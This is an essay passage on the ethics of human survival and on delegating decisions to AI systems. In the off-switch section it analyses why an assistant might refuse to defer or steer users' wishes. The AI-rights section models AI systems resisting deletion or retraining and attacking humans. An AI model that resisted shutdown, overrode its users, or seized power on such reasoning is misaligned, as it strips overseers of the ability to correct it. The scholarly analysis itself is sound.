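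Our descendants' aims could be parallel, orthogonal or anti-parallel to the ones we would have after reflection. Descendants with anti-parallel aims would see value exactly where we see harm. There are so many things to care about that aims which drift away from ours will almost certainly become orthogonal rather than anti-parallel. A standard example of orthogonal aims is an AI system whose only goal is to make paperclips. It does not value happy lives, but it does not aim to prevent them either. Similarly, descendants might not care whether some kind of being was free, but it would be strange if they wanted it to be unfree.

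This matters because more people would try to do good than to do harm. Brauner and Grosse-Holz suggest that altruists might create minds designed to be as happy as possible, which could produce far more welfare from the same resources than minds built for other work. In the table, suppose this raised the happiness in the wise and united future from 100 to 1,000. The average would become positive even on the suffering-focused view, at about +186. But if cruel agents could also increase suffering tenfold, the average would fall to -174, even though they control only 2 futures in 100. Whether survival is good on such a view may therefore depend on how rare cruelty is, and on whether any amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering.

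The argument about opposed aims also does much less to rule out harm from indifference. If every cruel future in the original table became an indifferent one, the suffering-focused average would improve only from -166 to -132. Brauner and Grosse-Holz acknowledge that people have done great harm without wanting to. Factory farmers want cheap meat, and slave owners wanted cheap labour. Unrelated aims can lead to opposed actions. Someone who wants to preserve a wild habitat does not want the animals in it to suffer, but may resist every attempt to change it for the animals' benefit.

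One commenter on *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* is pessimistic even about people who reflect carefully, expecting that many would accept enormous suffering in exchange for enormous happiness, or would believe in harsh retribution. In this view, the argument for keeping options open works best when the person keeping them open will also make the later choice, and humanity as a whole is a very different agent from that person. But someone who trusts only their own values should ask whether others would be equally entitled to distrust them, just as each of two rival parties can distrust how the other would spend money.

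### Who settles space if humans do not

So far extinction has counted as zero, which assumes that space stays empty without us. Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that another species that evolves on Earth, extraterrestrials, or an AI system built by people might settle it instead. They expect such settlers to share fewer of our values than our descendants would, since some of those values probably depend on human culture and the human brain.

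Suppose someone values human settlement at -10, and thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that others will settle the same region if humans die out. If settlement by others would be twice as bad, extinction has an expected value of -6 instead of 0. This person still thinks survival is worse, but by 4 instead of 10. If settlement by others would be four times as bad, extinction is worth -12 and survival becomes the better outcome. In general, survival is better for a pessimist if

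(chance that others settle) × (how many times worse they would be) > 1.

The adjustment is less clear for an optimist. If human settlement is worth +10, the advantage of survival falls from 10 to 8.5 when settlement by others is worth +5, and rises to 11.5 when settlement by others is worth -5. Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimate that pessimists should become considerably less negative about preventing extinction, and optimists moderately less positive.

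MacAskill has since argued that space is very unlikely to stay empty. In a comment on Hutchinson's *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (2026), he gave a less than 1 per cent chance that some event before 2100 will stop Earth-originating life from ever reaching the stars. He expects that if AI took control from people, it would settle space instead, and that if a pandemic killed everyone, another technological species would probably evolve. If he is right, a pessimist can hardly ever hope for an empty universe and has to compare different settlers. Extinction would also seldom remove the option of settling space, and would mainly change who holds it.

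### Learning more about what is good

Supporters of the original argument can also reply that today's pessimists might change their minds. Brauner and Grosse-Holz judge the future by the values we would hold after reflection. By that standard, someone who now holds a suffering-focused view should allow that the view may be mistaken and that a large, happy civilisation may be very good.

Allowing for this is reasonable, but it supports optimism only as far as the pessimist already doubts their view. Waiting brings further gains only if the people who reflect can act on what they conclude.

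Reflection may also not settle much. Rozendal notes that philosophers have proved several impossibility theorems about the value of populations of different sizes, so every known theory has consequences that many ethicists find unacceptable. He does not expect ethicists to agree soon, and he expects people to remain unsure about the distant future for a long time while having to make decisions that affect it. Doing nothing is one of those decisions, since it leaves present extinction risks in place.

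### The debate in 2025 and 2026

In March 2025 MacAskill took part in an online discussion about whether to focus on survival or the quality of the future. In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, Tremlett (2025) suggested asking whether any way of improving the future has as much moral support as preventing extinction.

In August 2025, MacAskill argued in *Introducing Better Futures* that improving the future is roughly as important as survival. He supposed that humanity has an 80 per cent chance of avoiding extinction or permanent loss of control this century, but that a surviving humanity will achieve only 10 per cent of the value of the best feasible future. Removing every threat to survival would then add 2 per cent of that value (20 per cent of 10 per cent). Making the surviving futures as good as possible would add 72 per cent (80 per cent of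 90 per cent), which is 36 times as much. Raising what survivors achieve from 10 per cent to 12.5 per cent would do as much good as removing the threats.

MacAskill also argues for giving survival less weight because a world that only just avoids extinction is more likely than others to be badly coordinated and poorly run. But he does not conclude that people should work only on improving the future, because its quality may be much harder to influence than the chance of survival.

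MacAskill aims for what he calls "viatopia", a state from which society can guide itself towards the best outcomes, whatever those turn out to be. The risk of catastrophe would be very low, many possible futures would still be open, people with many different moral views could flourish, and society would make major decisions after careful thought. In 2014 he had pointed out that survival keeps later choices available. Viatopia also requires that the people who inherit those choices be able to use them well, an ability Rozendal found missing.

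*Beyond Existential Risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) argues against making the prevention of existential catastrophe the only priority. It imagines a strong world government that would reduce the risk of extinction from 1 per cent to zero, but would make every future period 5 per cent less valuable by reducing diversity and increasing authoritarian control. If the future would otherwise be worth 100, refusing the government has an expected value of 99 and accepting it has an expected value of 95.

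They also describe how early decisions about space could become permanent. Star systems may be so far apart and so easy to defend that whoever first settles one can keep it indefinitely. The first division of territory might then fix which values govern each region. Among other measures, they suggest a temporary ban on settling or claiming resources beyond Earth. The ban would restrict later generations while it lasted, but it would preserve their option not to settle space, since nobody could easily recall settlers who had already left.

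MacAskill and Assadi show that whether human survival has positive or negative expected value depends heavily on moral theory. Some people think there is a limit to how good the future can be, and that a peaceful, happy society in our own solar system would come close to it. If there is no similar limit to how bad the future can be, a universe full of suffering would be vastly worse than that society is good. Since humanity could reach about 10²² star systems, even a 1 in 10²² chance of the worst outcome would make the expected value of survival negative. MacAskill and Assadi count this among the problems with using such a theory to defend a single-minded focus on existential risk. They recommend delaying or improving decisions that may become permanent.

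Hutchinson observed in May 2026 that people concerned with the very long term had become more worried about extreme concentrations of power and less about extinction. She was unsure how far to agree with them. She found it extremely hard to predict how present actions would affect the distant future, whereas extinction had an obvious lasting effect. She also suspected that some of the change reflected politics and fashion. MacAskill replied that there was a more than 50 per cent chance that some event before 2100 would meaningfully affect the long-term value of Earth-originating civilisation, though he thought an event with predictable effects was less likely.

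DiGiovanni (2026) raises a more general doubt in *Cluelessness*, which summarises his argument from "unawareness" of consequences that nobody has yet thought of. There may be so many of these consequences, and so little evidence about whether they would be good or bad, that we have no basis for ranking one long-term strategy above another. *AMA*, a question-and-answer session with him that summer, accompanied a competition for the best critiques of the argument.

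Unawareness may not be a good reason to preserve options. Later generations may discover what we have missed, but we are also unaware of much that will determine who they are and what they will do with their choices. The same difficulty applies to a ban on space settlement or a plan for better institutions, because nobody can list everything that either might lead to.

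## Leaving decisions to AI systems, and AI systems leaving them to people

People who leave a decision to an AI system choose their successor more directly than people who leave one to later generations. They can inspect the system, limit what it can do and sometimes take the decision back. When an AI system has to decide whether to act or ask a person first, the system is the current chooser and the person is the successor.

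Herrmann and colleagues argue that whether to delegate to an AI system depends on how accurate its beliefs are, how closely its aims match the person's, and its "reach", meaning the acts and problems open to it.

### Handing over every decision

In one of Herrmann and colleagues' examples, a person must choose between two bets and thinks it equally likely that A or B is true. One bet wins 1 if A is true and loses 1 if B is true, and the other does the reverse, so each has an expected value of 0 for the person. An agent with the same aims will be 80 per cent confident of A if A is true, and 90 per cent confident of B if B is true. The agent will therefore always pick the winning bet, so delegating to it has an expected value of 1.

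Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, worked out when a person should be willing to let such an agent make any decision at all. The person must "totally trust" the agent. This means that if the person learned that the agent's estimate of some quantity was at least a certain figure, the person's own estimate would be at least that figure too. In symbols, for every quantity X and every threshold t,

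E[X | the agent's estimate of X ≥ t] ≥ t,

where E is the person's expectation. The agent in the example passes this test. It expects the winning bet to pay 0.6 if A is true and 0.8 if B is true, and a person who learned this would expect the bet to pay 1.

An agent can be an excellent source of information and a terrible choice to make the decision. Dorst and colleagues describe an "anti-expert" that is always 80 per cent confident of the wrong answer. It always takes the losing bet, so delegating to it is worth -1. But a person who knew about this fault could ask for its opinion, bet the other way and always win. One popular theory of deference allowed people to defer to an anti-expert, because the theory depended only on what the agent would believe after learning its own opinions.

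Total trust allows some errors. The LessWrong post *local trust* describes a forecaster who is slightly overconfident. When her forecast is 75 per cent or higher, the chance of rain is 75 per cent, but when it is exactly 75 per cent, the chance is only 70 per cent. Someone who thinks rain is 40 per cent likely would refuse a bet on rain that costs 72 cents and pays a dollar. The forecaster would accept it whenever her forecast was 75 per cent or higher, and would gain 3 cents on average each time. Letting her decide is therefore better than deciding without her, though hearing her forecast and betting only when she was certain would be better still. This trust can be limited to the weather, so the same person could ignore her views on share prices.

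The condition for handing over every decision is much stricter if the agent may have different aims. Herrmann and colleagues proved that it requires the agent to share any preference between acts that the person would have after learning exactly what the agent believed and wanted. The theorem assumes that the agent knows its own beliefs and aims. It also assumes that acts can be combined freely, so that for any two acts there is a third that amounts to one of them in some circumstances and the other in the rest.

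That second assumption explains why a single disagreement is enough. Suppose the agent would pick the worse of two acts in one situation. Someone can construct a decision that offers those two acts in that situation and makes no difference in any other. Leaving that decision to the agent can only do harm.

A disagreement breaks the theorem's condition whether it is about a penny or a life, so the theorem does not show how much harm would result. It is therefore a good reason not to give an AI system authority over everything, but a poor reason to stop it from scheduling deliveries.

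### Handing over some decisions

In another of Herrmann and colleagues' examples, a box is equally likely to contain -5, 3 or 8. Opening it is worth 2 on average, so a person deciding alone will open it. Before deciding, an agent can learn one value the box does not contain. If the agent shares the person's aims, it will open the box unless it has ruled out the 8, so delegating is worth 2.33 on average. An agent might instead add a fixed amount to the value of opening, perhaps because it earns a commission.

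| Amount the agent adds to the value of opening | What it does | Value to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Between -1.5 and 1 | Opens unless it has ruled out the 8 | 2.33 |
| More than 1 | Always opens | 2.00 |
| Between -5.5 and -1.5 | Opens only if it has ruled out the -5 | 1.83 |

In the top row, the difference in aims does no harm because it never changes what the agent does. In Herrmann and colleagues' own version, the agent is equally likely to add 4 or subtract 3. Delegating is worth about 1.92, so the person does slightly better by deciding alone. If the agent were equally likely to add 4 or subtract 1, delegating would be worth 2.17, and the person should delegate even though half the time the agent would open the box whatever it had learned.

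People usually have to decide whether to delegate before they know exactly which decisions will come up. Herrmann and colleagues therefore weight each possible mistake in a decision by how likely that decision is to come up and how much depends on it.

An agent with greater reach will also face different decisions from the ones a person would face. It might conduct high-stakes negotiations automatically, or have ways of manipulating people that no human has. Suppose a person is equally likely to come across any one of three boxes, which are worth 2, 0 and -1.67 on average. The person will leave the last one closed, so their expected value is 0.67. An agent with the same beliefs and aims might instead come across one of five boxes, the same three plus two worth 2.5 and 5. If all five are equally likely, delegating to the agent has an expected value of 1.9.

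If the agent's aims differ from the person's, its extra reach can do harm. Suppose the last box would lose the person 20, but the agent has its own reasons to open it. Delegating is then worth -3.1. Opening the last box would cancel the whole advantage of delegating if it lost the person more than about 1.2.

Even a hostile agent can be useful if the worst it can do leaves the person better off than anything they could do alone. People who doubt an AI system's aims can therefore limit what it is able to do, as headquarters did with its regional manager. A system that can draft payments but not send them may be worth using even when one that can also send them is not.

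Experience can also show whether to delegate. Herrmann and colleagues simulated a person who repeatedly chose between deciding alone and delegating, and who followed a standard rule that tries both options often enough to compare them. The person settled on the better option as long as results did not vary too much. The researchers note that this method suits repeated, low-stakes decisions and becomes less useful as the stakes rise. A good record on small decisions is also weaker evidence about a system that can reason strategically, because such a system may behave well until something important depends on it.

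### When an AI system should ask first

In 2017 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed the "off-switch game", which shows how a machine could have a reason to let people switch it off. The machine's goal is to do what a person would prefer, but it has incomplete information about what that is. It can act, do nothing, or propose the act and let the person approve or reject it. Rejecting the proposal amounts to switching the machine off.

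*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) illustrates the game with an AI assistant that could book an expensive hotel. The assistant estimates that the benefit to its user is equally likely to be anything from -40 to 60, so booking at once is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks first, the user will approve 60 per cent of the time, with an average benefit of 30, so asking is worth 18. Leaving the choice to the user therefore has an option value of 8, for the same reason that free information is valuable in Good's theorem.

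The user may make mistakes, however, or the assistant may misunderstand the answer. Let e be the chance that the answer it acts on is wrong, whether or not the user would like the hotel. Asking is then worth

(1 - e) × 18 - e × 8 = 18 - 26e,

which is less than 10 if e is above 4/13, or about 31 per cent. Neth's main example concerns a more confident assistant, which thinks the benefit is between -10 and 90.

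| Chance of a wrong answer | Value of asking, benefit from -40 to 60 | Value of asking, benefit from -10 to 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18.0 | 40.5 |
| 1% | 17.7 | 40.1 |
| 2% | 17.5 | 39.7 |
| 10% | 15.4 | 36.4 |
| 40% | 7.6 | 24.1 |
| *Booking without asking* | *10.0* | *40.0* |

The confident assistant stops asking once wrong answers are more common than about 1.2 per cent. In general, if the benefit is equally likely to be anything from -a to b, and b is larger than a, asking is better as long as

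e < a²/(a² + b²).

As the assistant becomes surer that the user will like the hotel, *a* shrinks and the assistant tolerates fewer errors from the user. If it is certain, *a* is 0 and any chance of user error makes it act alone. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reports the related result that when people are not fully rational, a machine will leave its off-switch alone only if it is uncertain about what they want.

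Good's theorem still holds in these cases, because listening to someone is different from obeying them. Suppose 2 per cent of answers are wrong and the user tells the confident assistant not to book. The assistant becomes about 84 per cent sure that the user would dislike the hotel. But it still expects booking to gain about 2.8, because it thinks the user would lose only 5 on average if they disliked the hotel and would gain 45 if the answer was a mistake. It would book whatever the user said, so by its standards hearing the answer does no harm, but having to follow it does.

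Neth gives several other reasons why a machine might not defer. A machine built to give extra weight to the worst case may avoid information because it might be misleading. So may one that uses ranges of probabilities instead of exact figures. Even a machine that maximises expected value might reasonably be uncertain that it will respond correctly to what it learns, because exact updating can require more computation than any machine can manage. People also lie about what they want, sometimes to themselves. Designers could try to make the machine ignore the possibility of lying, but a machine with such a poor understanding of people would be bad at many other tasks. Finally, asking may influence what people want, and a machine could have a reason to steer them towards wishes that are easier to satisfy.

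One reply is that a machine should not always defer to people who make mistakes. Neth accepts that refusing to defer can be reasonable if the machine's starting beliefs are sensible, but a machine may also be wrong about how unreliable people are. In the first version of the hotel example, an assistant that thinks 40 per cent of answers are wrong will book without asking. If only 5 per cent are wrong, asking would have been worth 16.7 instead of 10. The off-switch game was appealing because designers would not have to specify a machine's aims exactly, since it would defer anyway. If deference depends on the machine's starting beliefs, designers have to get those right instead, which may be just as hard.

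The designer should therefore allow for errors that the machine cannot detect. Suppose 2 per cent of answers are wrong and the confident assistant books without asking. If it is right about the user's tastes, it gains 0.3 compared with asking. If it is wrong and the benefit ranges from -40 to 60, it loses 7.5. A designer who thinks this mistake is more than about 4 per cent likely should want the assistant to ask, even though the assistant's calculation favours booking. The case for asking is stronger when the act is irreversible. Neth borrows Stuart Russell's example of a machine whose plan to stop climate change would permanently turn the sky orange.

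### Firm rules and permanent power

A developer can make a decision in advance by giving an AI system a rule. *Claude's Constitution* describes how Anthropic wants its AI system Claude to behave. Anthropic generally prefers good values and judgment to strict rules, but thinks clear rules make most sense when mistakes would be very serious, when individual judgment may not be robust enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment would encourage manipulation.

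All of these conditions can apply to a decision that would give someone permanent power. Nobody could correct a mistake, a clever argument might mislead the system, and people who wanted power would have a strong reason to supply one. The constitution also opposes any group, including Anthropic, using AI to seize power illegitimately.

A rule against AI systems seizing power could have a terrible result in a rare emergency. If a hostile group were about to gain permanent control, an AI system might be able to stop it only by taking control itself. But a system that allowed itself this exception would also use it when it was mistaken or deceived about the emergency. The rule is worth having if such errors would be common or harmful enough to outweigh the real emergencies.

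Anthropic can change Claude's constitution, and expects that parts of its current thinking may later look deeply wrong. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Zvi Mowshowitz suggests that Anthropic promise to consult Amanda Askell, who helped write it, and the latest Claude Opus model about every change, and to announce publicly if it overrules either. He does not want amendments to be as hard as those to the American constitution, which need the approval of three quarters of the states. His proposal would leave Anthropic free to correct its mistakes but make it harder to weaken the document quietly.

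### What it would mean for an AI system to be wiser

People may eventually want to leave some unprecedented and irreversible decisions to AI systems. An obvious precaution is to make sure the systems become wiser before they decide, but it is hard to say what this would involve.

People cannot check an AI system's idea of a catastrophic mistake against events the way they can check its forecasts. That idea depends on philosophical questions, such as what to believe before there is any evidence, how to allow for consequences nobody has imagined, and which changes of mind count as progress instead of manipulation or drift. An AI system might do perfectly on every task with a checkable answer, and have no goal of taking power from people, but still start with views on these questions that its makers would reject after careful thought.

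Giving the system more time to reflect may not solve this, because it needs some standard for judging its own reflection. If it relies on methods that have worked before, it has to decide what counts as working and whether past success is relevant to an entirely new situation. If it consults its makers' recorded opinions, it has to decide how to correct those opinions for the makers' ignorance and confusion. Both approaches depend on the kind of judgment the system was trying to improve.

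Even a commitment to follow wiser judgment can lock in a mistake. Suppose an AI system commits to doing whatever a perfectly wise version of its original self would have wanted. It assumes that a wise agent would use the system's current theory of probability, and writes this assumption into the commitment. If the system later decides that the theory is wrong, it will still have to follow it.

For these reasons, people cannot safely leave all the philosophical work to later AI systems. The first systems they trust will shape the views of the systems that follow, much as each generation of trustees shapes the choice left to the next. Leaving the work to people instead would not solve the problem, because someone would have to decide which people to trust, and competition between companies or governments might favour people with convenient views over people who reason well.

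People can delegate decisions without first settling centuries-old philosophical questions, but they need a starting point from which later reasoners, human or artificial, could recognise and correct errors. How much philosophy that requires is uncertain. The problem is limited to irreversible decisions, and when such a decision is not urgent, an AI system can leave it open while people and other systems examine its reasoning.

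### Letting AI systems own property and make contracts

Some AI systems may end up with aims that conflict with people's despite their makers' efforts. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that people would then be safer if the systems could make contracts, own property and sue anyone who harmed them, as companies already can. The argument does not depend on whether AI systems are conscious. Salib and Goldstein accept that it might be wise to ban such systems until their makers can ensure they are safe, but see many obstacles to doing so.

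Under current law, AI systems are property, and their owners may delete or retrain them at will. A company has a strong reason to do this to a system whose aims differ from its own. A system that foresees this has a reason to resist, and people then have a reason to strike first. Salib and Goldstein model this conflict with invented payoffs, where attacking means trying to disable the other side permanently.

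| | AI systems attack | AI systems do not attack |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI systems 0 |
| **People do not attack** | People 0, AI systems 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would each get 3,000 if neither attacked. Like the warehouse owner's power to pay a ransom, the power to delete an AI system does harm here by changing what the other side does.

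Giving AI systems only a right not to be deleted would be a fragile arrangement. People could still make the systems work for them, but would have to treat them somewhat better. In Salib and Goldstein's example, AI systems get a payoff of 1,500 if they obey, more than the 1,000 they would get by fighting, and people get 3,500. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, giving the systems the 1,000 they need would leave people with 2,999. People would then rather leave the systems alone and get 3,000, and if they did, the systems would gain by attacking. The right would also burden people, so AI systems would have reason to doubt that it would last.

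Contracts are more promising because both sides gain from them. A contract not to go to war would be useless, since after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. But courts could enforce small bargains, such as trading computing time for a new vaccine. If each bargain is worth 3 to each side, and a surprise attack could gain the attacker 5,000, then each side gains more from 1,667 bargains than from attacking, so both do better to keep trading.

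That calculation gives distant bargains the same weight as immediate ones. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting the future would generally just mean more bargains were needed. This is true only if the discount is small. If each bargain counts for a fraction d less than the one before, an endless series is worth 3/d. When d is 0.06 per cent, this is exactly 5,000, and at any higher rate no number of bargains is enough. An AI system that expected people to have nothing left to sell within a few years might therefore still prefer to attack.

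Peace also depends on what each side expects. If one side is sure that the other will attack, its best response is still to attack. If lasting trade is worth 10,000 to each side, trading is the better choice as long as the chance that the other side attacks is below 5/6. If trade is worth 6,000, the limit falls to 1/2. Salib and Goldstein therefore recommend granting AI systems rights before they are dangerous, to show that people intend to cooperate. The signal is credible because people could have kept everything that those weaker systems produced.

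Trade between people and AI systems may remain worthwhile even if the systems become better than people at everything. Suppose an AI system can do research worth 100 in an hour, or maintenance worth 10. If people can do the same maintenance in ten hours, the system can pay them anything less than 10 for it and still gain, because its hour stays free for research. But the system gains from trade only if people are not using resources it needs more. If the energy that keeps them alive for those ten hours could run the system for two hours, the system would gain more by taking it.

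Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade promotes peace between people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious conflict today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These findings are encouraging, but they concern people, who have similar basic needs and whose abilities grow far more slowly than those of AI systems.

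The most serious objection is that AI systems could use their earnings to become powerful enough to win a later war easily. Salib and Goldstein reply that in their model a moderately powerful system without rights will attack anyway, so granting rights can only postpone or prevent the conflict. This reply is weaker if an early conflict is less likely. Suppose people would have an even chance of winning an early war and no chance of winning a later one. If an early war is certain without rights, withholding them means people lose half the time, so granting rights is better as long as the chance of a later war is below 50 per cent. If the chance of an early war is only 20 per cent, withholding rights means people lose 10 per cent of the time, so granting them is better only if the chance of a later war is below 10 per cent.

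Salib and Goldstein would reduce the danger by attaching duties to the rights. The law could forbid AI systems to improve themselves without human oversight or to buy weapons or political influence, and could require them to report how they use their computing power. Because a violation might do no immediate harm, fines would depend on how much it helped a system escape control. People could also prepare ways to make a war less rewarding, such as a device that would cripple the production of advanced chips.

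Another practical question is whether companies could profit from AI systems that have rights, which Salib discussed in episode 44 of the podcast *AXRP* (2025). A company that has to bargain with a system for its work will earn less from it than one that owns everything the system produces. Companies would therefore have a reason to move to countries that granted AI systems no rights, or to build systems just below the level of ability that qualified for rights.

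AI systems' rights may also be hard to withdraw once the systems are part of ordinary economic life. Salib and Goldstein think people would unite to withdraw these rights if AI systems did something frightening enough. They also think this would raise fewer moral difficulties than overriding human rights, because AI systems' rights would exist to keep humans safe. But the easier the rights are to withdraw, the less reason AI systems have to rely on them. The law could state in advance which acts would forfeit the rights and let an independent court decide each case. That would reassure a system that intended to follow the rules, but it would not stop a system from growing steadily richer and more powerful without breaking any.
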